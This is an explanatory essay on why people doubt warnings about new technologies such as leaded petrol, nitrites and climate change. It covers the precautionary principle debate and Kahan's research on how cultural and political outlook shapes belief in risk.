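# Public scepticism of warnings about new technology: who doubts them, why, and how often the doubters were right

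## Warnings about technology and how they are dismissed

A technology warning is a public claim that a technology does, will or may cause a stated harm. Scientists, engineers, campaigners and company insiders have made such claims about leaded petrol, nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, computers that could not handle the year 2000 and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Each warning had doubters who dismissed it as hype, alarmism or self-interest, sometimes without answering its evidence. Some of the doubters were badly wrong and some were right. Psychologists, political scientists, historians and lawyers have studied who doubts such warnings and why.

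The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies whose first volume appeared in 2001, describes regulation as weighing the harm of holding back useful inventions with overly restrictive rules against the harm of letting hazards through with overly permissive ones. Officials usually have to choose before the science is settled.

### The parts of a warning

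A complete warning has four parts: the harm, its size, its likelihood and its date. It helps to keep these separate, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in 2000 a chemist warns that a new plastic lining for old lead water pipes will release a compound that damages the kidneys. The chemist puts the chance that it will make 10,000 people ill by 2010 at 70 per cent. By 2020 doctors have traced kidney damage in 600 people to the lining, and the first of them fell ill in 2014.

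The chemist was right about the harm, but overestimated its size by a factor of about seventeen and predicted it at least four years too early. The 70 per cent probability is harder to assess, because one outcome cannot show whether the odds were well judged.

A warning can be fully right, or right about the kind of harm but wrong about its size or date. It can also identify the right technology but the wrong harm, as when a substance turns out to cause a different cancer from the one predicted. It counts as a false alarm only if later evidence shows that the harm was not real. The warnings about acid rain were partly right. Some American critics held that it posed little or no threat to the country's forests, crops or lakes. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), class it as a real risk. Against the critics, they cite a 1996 federal assessment that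 found no known damage in most forests but real damage in sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Someone who remembered a warning of dying forests everywhere could read the same assessment as vindicating the critics.

Many real warnings leave out two or three of the parts. "This will cause cancer", for example, states only the harm. Nobody can refute a warning without a date, because the harm could still happen. A critic can also fill in the missing parts with the most extreme reading and refute that instead.

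### Why one quiet decade proves little

Likelihood causes the most confusion. If the chemist had put the chance of illness at 10 per cent, the most likely outcome by far would have been that nobody fell ill, so a decade without illness would be consistent with the warning.

It would still count for something, and the amount is easy to work out. Take an onlooker who starts undecided, giving even odds to the chemist's 10 per cent and to a manufacturer who puts the chance at zero. A harmless decade had a probability of 0.9 if the chemist was right and 1 if the manufacturer was. The onlooker's confidence in the chemist should therefore become

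0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

which is a fall from 50 per cent to 47. If the chemist gave ten separate warnings of this kind and none came true, the figure would drop to about 26 per cent, which is a serious loss of credit. One real outbreak, on the other hand, would finish off the manufacturer's claim at once.

The same arithmetic also makes careless warnings hard to detect, because a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 10 per cent was wrong. Such forecasts can only be tested as a group. Of a hundred independent warnings at 10 per cent each, about ten should come true.

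In *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman writes that safety professionals tend to see a near miss, an accident that almost happened, as a warning, while almost everyone else takes it as evidence that the risk is low. He hypothesises that the difference comes from prior knowledge, with people who already know that a behaviour often causes accidents seeing a lucky escape and others seeing a behaviour that turned out fine.

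A small chance of harm can also be worth acting on. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. He points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1 per cent risk of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. Sunstein adds that a one-in-a-billion chance does not justify a huge outlay unless the harm would be truly catastrophic.

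### Five ways to dismiss a warning

Critics of the pipe-lining warning have five main replies open to them.

- The evidence is weak: the chemist fed rats doses that no tap would ever deliver.
- The chemist gains from the warning, perhaps through shares in a copper-pipe company.
- The chemist is an alarmist, or hates progress.
- Earlier scares about drinking water came to nothing.
- The lining is worth the risk, because it keeps lead out of the water.

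The complaint about the rats addresses the claim itself, because if it holds, there is less reason to expect kidney damage. The demand for certainty is a similar objection, but it gives no reason to doubt the claim. Sunstein cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no steps with economic costs until "we are sure" global warming is a problem. Evidence can fall well short of proof and still justify a precaution, just as people buy smoke alarms without being sure they will have a fire.

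The charges of self-interest and alarmism are aimed at the chemist, and logicians call such replies *ad hominem*, "to the person". In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock disputes that they are a fallacy but sets out the textbook view, which distinguishes three kinds: plain abuse, the allegation of a selfish motive or fixed bias, and the retort that the critic does the same thing. The textbooks treat all three as irrelevant to whether the claim is true, since owning shares in copper pipes, for example, does not change what the lining releases into the water.

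A warner's honesty and motives do matter when the evidence is the warner's own word, as when an employee reports having seen test results that the company keeps secret. Charges of self-interest are also sometimes true. Sunstein notes that European farmers have invoked precaution against genetically modified crops partly to hold off American competitors. That is a good reason to check the farmers' evidence more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is sound.

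Personal attacks on scientists can be effective. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 college students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims, each accompanied by an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both. The personal attacks appeared to shift attitudes about as much as the attacks on the evidence did. Reading written claims in an experiment differs from following a public dispute for years, but the result helps to explain why so much of the argument in such disputes is personal. Lay critics use both kinds of argument. *Are we bad winners*, a study of how Finnish readers received the World Happiness Report, describes earlier research on online comments about homoeopathy, genetically modified organisms, refugee crime and childhood vaccination. Commenters based their criticism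 on the researchers' methods and the complexity of the subject, as well as on the researchers' expertise and motives.

The appeal to earlier scares falls somewhere in between. It uses the record of similar past warnings as a base rate, a starting estimate of how likely the new one is to be right. This is sound if the old cases resemble the new one and somebody has counted them properly, but often nobody has. Hansen and Tickner found books and articles listing "eco-myths", "unfounded health scares" and "environmental hoaxes", each with its own criteria for inclusion, often not clearly stated. Even a good base rate has to give way to direct evidence about the lining.

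People who argue from a technology's benefits can accept everything the chemist says and dispute only what to do about it. Critics often confuse this argument with the claim that a warning was unfounded. In the late 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, the preservatives in bacon and ham, after scientists found that they form cancer-causing compounds in the body. The regulators decided against a ban because nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. Two later critics called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner object, convincingly, that the dangers of a ban do not show that the original worry was unfounded. The government acted on both risks. In 1978 it ordered lower nitrite levels and an added ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction, and within a year of the start of official monitoring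 nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds.

### Right or wrong, acted on or not

Once time has passed, the obvious way to sort warnings is by two questions: was the warning right, and did anyone act on it?

| | People acted | People did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning was right** | Averted harm: the harm did not happen, or stayed small | Missed warning: the harm happened |
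| **The warning was wrong** | False alarm with a cost, such as needless regulation | False alarm that did little damage |

Leaded petrol belongs at the top right. For the bottom left, Hansen and Tickner offer saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had to carry a warning label in the United States from 1977 because officials believed it caused cancer in people. They count regulation as needless (a "regulatory false positive") only if the authorities acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not there. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of the European Environment Agency's series, calls the opposite error a "false negative", meaning that an early warning existed and nobody took preventive action.

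Many cases don't fit a single category. Averted harms are the hardest to classify because they look like false alarms. In both cases people gave warnings and spent money, and then nothing happened. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the spending, which nobody observed, though a town or country that ignored the warning can sometimes serve as a comparison. The sociologist Robert Merton called a forecast that fails because people heard it a "self-defeating prediction". *Unintended Consequences*, an Econlib encyclopedia entry, gives the example of the twentieth-century warning that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. How much credit the warning deserves is debatable, since plant breeders had other reasons to want better crops.

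Unresolved cases have no category of their own. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, most scientific reviews had found that mobile phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, and several had found too little information about longer use. A critic who counts this as a false alarm is treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) accused an earlier publication of Hansen and Tickner's research of the opposite mistake, labelling many highly uncertain risks "real" where no harm had come to light. In any count of warnings, the total in each category depends on where the unresolved cases are placed.

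Another problem is that "people acted" doesn't specify who acted. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no such link, and in 2004 most of the researchers behind the study withdrew their support for the finding. No government restricted the vaccine, so if only government action counts, this was a false alarm that nobody acted on. But some British parents avoided the vaccine, and vaccination rates fell.

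### The precautionary principle

Officials have to decide before the table can be filled in. The best-known rule for such decisions is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full proof of harm is not a reason to delay preventive action.

The standard weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Under this principle, the water authority could not shelve the chemist's report on the pipe lining merely because the studies are incomplete, but the principle does not specify what the authority should do next.

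A stronger form of the precautionary principle came from a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* drops the requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It also moves the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity. The manufacturer would have to show that the lining is safe, whereas ordinary rules would require the chemist to show that it is dangerous.

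Many other versions lie between and beyond these. Sunstein borrows a scale of four from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Under the second, regulators keep exposure some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires firms to use the best available technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk, and the strictest bans the activity unless they can show the same. Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, argues from the debate over biotechnology that the labels "weak" and "strong" are ambiguous.

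Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He objects to the strong form because it forbids both action and inaction, which goes further than the usual complaint about expense. If a possible risk to health is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids the lining. But it also forbids leaving the pipes alone, because people would go on drinking water from lead pipes, which may harm them too. Sunstein gives real cases of the same problem. Slow, careful approval of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Tighter limits on arsenic in American tap water might have saved anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives a year, yet the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some local suppliers and send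 people to private wells with even more arsenic. On this account, the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time, usually the new or vivid one, and forget the remedy's own risks.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to repair it in several ways. One is to apply it only when the evidence for a harm reaches a certain strength. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, shows that this fails because the evidence for the precaution's own side effects may reach that strength too. He proposes two conditions instead. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also rule it out. Efficiency requires choosing the cheapest of the precautions that pass this test. "Ban anything that might do irreversible harm" fails the consistency test in the pipe case because it rules out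 both the lining and the ban. "Where there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, use a substitute if one is feasible" may pass, and would favour copper pipes, provided there is no similar evidence against copper.

This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it works by taking the risks of the remedy into account, as Sunstein asked, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. In *Precautionary Principle*, Munthe (2020) argues that both failing to take precautions and taking them have moral drawbacks, and that a sound version of the principle must specify how much of the second is worth accepting to avoid the first. For the weak form of the principle, Sunstein suggests that the response should grow with the evidence, from more research when the signs are faint, to public disclosure when they are firmer, to legal controls when they are stronger still.

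### Doubting the reassurance

People doubt assurances that a technology is safe for much the same reasons they doubt warnings. They say that the tests were too short, that the regulator is too close to the industry, or that they were told the last technology was safe too. Some of this doubt is justified. The European Environment Agency's second volume found, in nine histories of hazards including lead in petrol, that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier and that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

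People who take warnings seriously also attack their opponents' motives. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution*, a chapter defending the precautionary principle, attributes much of the opposition to "vested interests" and to scientists too attached to conventional ways of thinking. That may well be true of many opponents, but it doesn't refute Sunstein's argument, just as the copper shares don't refute the chemist's. Similarly, Joel Tickner took part in the Wingspread meeting before he helped judge which alarms had been false, but those judgements still have to be checked case by case.

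The word "sceptic" means little unless we know which claim the person doubts. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine, for example, distrusted health agencies around the world because they believed a warning based on a study of twelve children.

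## How political and cultural outlook shapes belief in a warning

People who doubt one warning about technology tend to doubt others. Americans who play down the danger of global warming, for example, tend to play down nuclear waste and air pollution as well. The evidence on these subjects has little in common, so anyone who judged each warning purely on its merits could easily accept one and reject another. The pattern suggests that doubt depends partly on the people themselves. The best-known explanation is that beliefs about danger follow beliefs about how society should be organised.

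### The cultural theory of risk

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people's way of life shapes which dangers they believe in. Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, summarises their argument as two claims. The first is that believing in a particular danger helps some ways of life and threatens others, because a danger usually comes with someone to blame. If a factory is poisoning a river, its owners have done wrong and somebody ought to restrain them. The second is that people drift towards the beliefs that help their own way of life. Someone who resents the power of factory owners will more readily believe the river is poisoned than someone who admires them.

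Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is how much people depend on one another. People compete and fend for themselves when group is weak, and share and cooperate when it is strong. Grid is how much rank based on sex, age, family or office determines what a person may do.

Douglas and Wildavsky used this scheme to predict who would believe warnings about industry and the environment. They expected individualists to dismiss the warnings, because accepting them would lead to restrictions on business. People who favour hierarchy would dismiss them too, because such warnings imply that the people in charge have been incompetent. Egalitarians with strong group ties would believe the warnings, since they already see industry as a source of unfairness.

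No group is fearful or fearless about everything. Kahan imagines an American rancher who scoffs at the idea that methane from his cattle is warming the planet but worries a good deal about the collapse of traditional morals.

The theory left unclear how a way of life leads people to hold particular beliefs. Douglas and Wildavsky answered that people hold these beliefs because the beliefs sustain that way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation because it seems to credit a group with intentions of its own.

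### Measuring outlook

Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues tried to use ordinary psychology to explain how political and cultural outlook shapes belief in a warning. They use the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their values.

They first needed a way to measure the values. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's former doctoral student, had made the earliest attempt around 1990 by surveying residents of San Francisco and Oakland. Dake built a separate scale for each outlook, but the answers within a scale were often only weakly correlated. A person could also score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory does not predict what such a person will fear.

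Kahan's team instead gave each person a single position on each of two scales. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People move towards the hierarchical end by agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and towards the egalitarian end by agreeing that the distribution of wealth should be more equal. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism. A typical individualist item is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and a typical communitarian one is that society has a responsibility to meet everyone's basic needs.

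Most of the published results compare hierarchical individualists, who favour clear social ranks and free markets, with their opposites, egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and collective provision.

### From values to beliefs

Kahan's account of how values become beliefs starts with the social risk of disagreeing with one's friends. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) give the example of a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who tells colleagues that climate change is frightening. The colleagues may well shun this person. Being wrong about the climate does the worker no harm, because one person's opinion has no measurable effect on the weather. The worker therefore has a good reason to believe what the people around the refinery believe, and an English professor in Boston whose colleagues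 all take the opposite view has the same reason to agree with them.

People don't make this calculation consciously. According to Kahan, the pressure to fit in affects how they handle information. They look for evidence that supports their group's position and for flaws in the rest. They trust experts more when those experts seem to share their values. They also notice and remember events that support their group's position. After a school shooting, some people conclude that guns are more dangerous than they had thought, while others conclude that it is more dangerous to leave law-abiding citizens unarmed.

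On this account, facts alone will not settle a dispute, because each side's outlook affects which facts it accepts. Several experiments have tested parts of the sequence.

### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) surveyed about 1,500 American adults for *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asking what most expert scientists think about three disputed claims. *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, reports the answers as a statistical model's estimated percentages for people with each of two opposite outlooks.

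Some 72 per cent of egalitarian communitarians thought that most experts agreed that human activity is causing global warming, against 16 per cent of hierarchical individualists. Most hierarchical individualists (57 per cent) thought that scientists were divided. The difference was smaller and in the other direction on whether radioactive waste can be buried safely deep underground. Some 33 per cent of hierarchical individualists thought that most experts agreed that it can and 20 per cent that most disagreed, compared with 19 and 36 per cent of egalitarian communitarians. Some 44 per cent of hierarchical individualists thought that most experts agreed that letting law-abiding adults carry concealed handguns reduces violent crime, while 51 per cent of egalitarian communitarians thought that most experts disagreed.

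So the two groups disagreed about what scientists think, which is different from rejecting science. Both could sincerely claim that the experts agreed with them.

An experiment in the same study suggests how this happens. The researchers invented three authors with impressive careers, including a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a Harvard doctorate and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read a text in which the meteorologist said the human role in global warming was beyond reasonable dispute. Others read one in which the same man called that conclusion premature. The researchers then asked whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, and the table shows the estimated share who agreed. For handguns, the "warning" text argued that concealed-carry laws increase crime.

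| Author's subject | Hierarchical individualists, author warns | Hierarchical individualists, author reassures | Egalitarian communitarians, author warns | Egalitarian communitarians, author reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 27% | 90% | 86% | 45% |
| Nuclear waste | 63% | 80% | 88% | 60% |
| Concealed handguns | 26% | 89% | 80% | 45% |

Both groups rated the author lower for taking the position they disliked. If people do the same outside the laboratory, the people they consider "real experts" will mostly be those who agree with them.

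The speaker's apparent values matter as well as the message. The same set of slides describes an experiment, also with 1,500 people, on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. With no arguments to read, 61 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 66 per cent of egalitarian communitarians agreed that the vaccine was safe for young girls. The researchers then supplied arguments on both sides, attributed to fictional experts whose values were easy to guess. When each expert took the expected side, agreement was 47 and 71 per cent. When the experts swapped sides, it was 61 and 58 per cent, and the gap nearly disappeared. When experts of both outlooks argued each side, the gap was not reliably smaller than when the arguments were not attributed to anyone.

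### Balanced information about nanotechnology

To see how opinions begin, Kahan's team chose to study nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Most people already have opinions about global warming and guns, but about 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

Researchers gave some of about 1,850 participants a balanced account of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology and gave the rest no information. Among the uninformed, 61 per cent of hierarchical individualists and the same share of egalitarian communitarians thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who had read the account, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and they compare different people, since nobody gave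 an opinion both before and after reading. The gap is still remarkably large for a short text about an unfamiliar subject.

The experiment also refuted the theory that the public would come to like nanotechnology as more people learned about it. That theory rested on earlier polls, in which the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. But those people also thought nuclear power, genetically modified food and private guns were safe, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. They were disproportionately hierarchical individualists, who were inclined both to read about new technology and to approve of it.

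*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a follow-up that changed which use of nanotechnology participants had in mind. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists more favourable and egalitarians more worried, while emphasising pollution monitoring did the reverse. Combining the two, with companies making money by cleaning up the environment, did not please everybody, although the researchers had hoped it would. Mentioning uses against frightening hazards, such as arsenic in groundwater, made people think that nanotechnology itself was riskier.

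Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Such conflicts are exceptions, however. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, acknowledges that most Americans of every outlook think highly of scientists and divide only over a small number of issues on which opinions have become signs of group loyalty. Outlook alone does not explain why nuclear power became one of those issues and most other technologies did not. One likely reason is elite cues, the signals by which politicians and campaigners tell their followers what position to take.

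### The white male effect

In 1994 a group led by the psychologist Paul Slovic reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans' views on a range of hazards. According to the magazine Undark (2021), white men rated every category of threat as smaller and more acceptable than white women and non-white people did. Slovic's group named this the white male effect.

The name "white male effect" is slightly misleading, because most white men contribute little to it. *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a later paper on the subject, traces the difference between white men and everyone else mainly to about 30 per cent of white men, who judged the risks to be extremely low. The paper favours a social and political explanation over a biological one, which would have to account for why the other 70 per cent did not judge the risks the same way.

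Kahan's team proposed that white men with hierarchical values are especially sceptical of environmental warnings because they have the most to lose. In a traditional hierarchy, the white men who run industry and government get their standing from the activities these warnings criticise, whereas women with the same values get theirs mainly from the home. A survey of 1,800 people fitted this idea. Racial differences in concern about the environment disappeared once the researchers took account of how hierarchical and individualistic people's values were, and sex differences disappeared once they also allowed for the unusually strong scepticism of hierarchical white men. They found a similar pattern for guns.

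The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) questioned what such surveys measure. One item asked whether women who have abortions are putting their health in danger. Gelman's impression was that the medical risk is low, but an opponent of abortion might say yes to express disapproval. That answer would be more a political statement than an estimate of danger, and the same could be true of some answers about nuclear power or the climate. Gelman did not consider the objection devastating.

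The effect also does not show who is right. White men who see little danger might be complacent, or everyone else might be too anxious, and only evidence about each hazard can show which.

### Are better-informed people more divided?

A common view is that people dismiss scientific warnings because they don't understand the science. If so, people who know more science should worry more about climate change, and the gap in concern between cultural groups should shrink as knowledge grows.

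Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. The researchers measured knowledge with simple questions about physics and biology, and numeracy, or skill with numbers, with word problems. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more. (The answer is five cents.)

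Kahan and colleagues found that more knowledgeable and numerate people were very slightly less worried about climate change on average. Concern rose with skill among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the most capable people were the most divided. They were also the most divided over nuclear power. The researchers suggested that able people use their ability to defend their group's position.

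The survey offers only weak support for this famous idea. The correlations between skill and concern were 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, which means skill accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers within each group. A survey also can't show why the pattern exists. Well-informed people may follow politics more closely and know better what their own side thinks. A 2022 paper, *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, reports a similar pattern in attitudes to immigration and notes that the pattern could have other explanations.

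A later experiment by Kahan's group seemed to provide the missing proof. Participants had to interpret a small table of results that was easy to misread. Suppose that crime fell in 200 cities with a gun law and rose in 100, and that it fell in 100 cities without the law and rose in 20. The 200 stands out, but the cities without the law did better, because the ratio of falls to rises was five to one there and only two to one in cities with the law. Numerate people were better at reading such tables correctly when the right answer suited their politics or the table was about a skin cream. They lost this advantage when the right answer was politically unwelcome.

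The result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had objected that the samples in some of the failed attempts did not represent the American public, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. They tested gun control and four other political subjects.

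People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so there was some bias. But numerate people did better by the same margin whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original subject, the less numerate half showed a clear political bias, compared with hardly any in the more numerate half.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found that participants judged made-up climate studies partly by whether they liked the conclusions. More numerate participants were more even-handed overall, but the test of whether numeracy changed how much their existing attitudes influenced them was inconclusive.

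These results suggest that people's outlook affects how they read evidence, and that knowing more science does not reliably bring opposing groups together. The best test of the claim that cleverness makes this bias worse did not support it.

### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Some people may accept a warning more readily if they don't object to what it would require. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it.

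Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, followed by a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it relied on the free market and green inventions, 55 per cent did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. Another experiment, on violent burglary, showed the same tendency on the left, with supporters of gun control playing down the number of break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

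A change from 22 to 55 per cent is very large for a difference in wording, and it deserves caution. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If half of the largest sample were Republicans, fewer than 50 of them would have read each version, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points. The researchers called for larger samples.

Kahan's team had earlier reported a similar experiment with 750 people. Participants read a news story in which a scientific panel on global warming recommended either tighter pollution controls or more nuclear power. The facts about warming were identical in both versions. The gap between individualists and communitarians in how they judged the risk of warming depended on which remedy the panel recommended. Two groups of researchers have therefore found that the proposed remedy affects belief in the problem, although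 the size of the effect is uncertain.

Kahan and Troy Campbell disagree about why political outlook affects whether people believe a warning. Kahan attributes it to group loyalty. Campbell told VICE News that it has to do with a person's own ideology and not with belonging to a party or group. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because people tend to join groups that share their ideology.

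Whatever its cause, this is the same mistake critics made about nitrites in bacon, when they treated the drawbacks of a ban as evidence against the danger.

### How much outlook explains

The oldest complaint about cultural theory is that outlook explains only a small part of why people see risk differently. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, has made this argument for decades. Kahan usually compares people in opposite corners of a chart of outlooks, which exaggerates the effect of outlook because it leaves out people in the middle and in the other two corners.

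Political and cultural outlook seems to matter a good deal to how people judge the risk of climate change. In a survey of 1,540 adults, hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 out of 10 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. If each group made up a quarter of the sample, the difference between them would account for roughly a fifth of all the variation in the answers, which is a lot for survey research. But climate change is one of the most political risks, and outlook probably explains far less of the variation for hazards that nobody campaigns about.

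Critics also suspect that the scales measure only party politics. Kahan and colleagues reply that the average hierarchical individualist in their survey was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian a slightly liberal one who leaned Democratic. Yet these two groups disagreed more about climate change than party and ideology alone would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

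This shows that the scales measure something that a question about party misses, but it doesn't show that this is culture. A dozen questions about equality, welfare and regulation may just measure a person's politics more precisely than a party label does. Some of the questions are also very similar to the doubts they are supposed to explain. Unsurprisingly, people who call government regulation a waste of time and money also doubt risks that would justify more of it.

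The scales may also work poorly outside the United States. Douglas told Kahan's team that their questions had an "American feel", especially those on hierarchy, which draw on the country's history of racial division. Sjöberg found that Dake's questions worked badly in translation, and Kahan suspects that his team's newer ones would do no better. He argues that the outlooks may exist everywhere, but that different countries need different questions to measure them. A Swede or a Brazilian, for example, has no reason to react as an American does to a remark about welfare cheats.

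That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a survey abroad finds no link between outlook and risk, a defender can always say the researchers asked the wrong questions. The broad pattern does turn up in other research. *Cultural worldviews and waste sorting among urban Chinese dwellers*, a 2024 study, reviews earlier work in which egalitarians saw more environmental risk and individualists and supporters of hierarchy saw less. Fatalism, which Kahan leaves out but many versions of the theory include as a fourth outlook, was mostly unrelated to perceived risk.

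The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised a more radical objection from within cultural theory. He argued that outlooks belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move between, say, the office and the family. Kahan proposed testing this by randomly assigning people to different settings and seeing whether their views on risk changed, but he knew of nobody who had done this.

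### Loyalty or honest disagreement?

In all of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people who reject unwelcome evidence are protecting their standing in a group or reasoning soundly from different starting points.

Suppose that two people hear an unfamiliar scientist say that humans are causing global warming. One is already 80 per cent confident that this is true, the other only 20 per cent. Both think it equally likely that the scientist is reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, or no better than a coin toss. For the doubter, a reliable scientist would have said this with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a coin-tosser with a probability of 0.5. The doubter's confidence that the scientist is reliable should therefore become

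0.5 × 0.26 / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

which is a fall from 50 per cent to 34. The same sum for the believer gives a rise to 60 per cent. So the doubter should think less of the scientist and the believer should think more, just as the participants did with the invented meteorologist, and neither has anything to protect. Most people would react the same way to a geographer with excellent degrees who announced that the Earth was flat.

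Even so, the doubter should move somewhat towards the scientist's view. On these figures, the doubter's confidence in the claim rises from 20 to 37 per cent and the believer's from 80 to 90. People who reason honestly should usually shift in the same direction after hearing a single clear message, whereas people defending their group might hold to their original view.

The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, argues that Kahan's theory of cultural cognition has mostly failed. If Kahan were right, telling the public that scientists agree about climate change should drive the two sides further apart, and it mostly hasn't. In an earlier exchange with van der Linden, Kahan and Carpenter, in *Reply to 'Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma'*, pointed out that, according to the National Academy of Sciences, laboratory studies have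 discredited the idea that ignorance of science causes political conflict. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why telling people about the scientific consensus has mostly not widened the divide.

The largest recent test supports van der Linden on this point. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited kinds of message on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about equally well on both parties. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that messages about the scientific consensus did most to persuade people that the world has warmed. No message increased donations to environmental causes. Because both parties moved by a similar small amount, the gap between them changed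 little, which may be why Kahan's surveys and van der Linden's experiments can both be accurate.

The nanotechnology result is harder to explain as honest reasoning, because the groups' opinions did move further apart. But the text contained arguments on both sides, so readers who generally trust business could have believed the part about benefits, and readers who distrust it the part about risks, without caring what their friends would think.

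A direct test of whether motives shape belief has to change people's motives and nothing else. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, point out that most research on party loyalty cannot do this, because researchers cannot assign people to parties at random. They used a financial motive instead. Some of their 4,000 American participants could take $20 that would otherwise go to a climate charity, and about four in ten did. Having this option gave them a reason to persuade themselves that climate change was doubtful. The other participants could only divide the money between two charities. Both groups then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of warming, and were paid for accuracy.

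The tempted group guessed 33 on average and the others guessed 36. Chance could easily explain the difference, which was in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected. Temptation also didn't make people more likely to choose a video that played down climate change. The experiment didn't test loyalty to friends or party, which may be a stronger motive than $20, but it suggests that people are less ready to deceive themselves about the climate than many accounts of denial assume.

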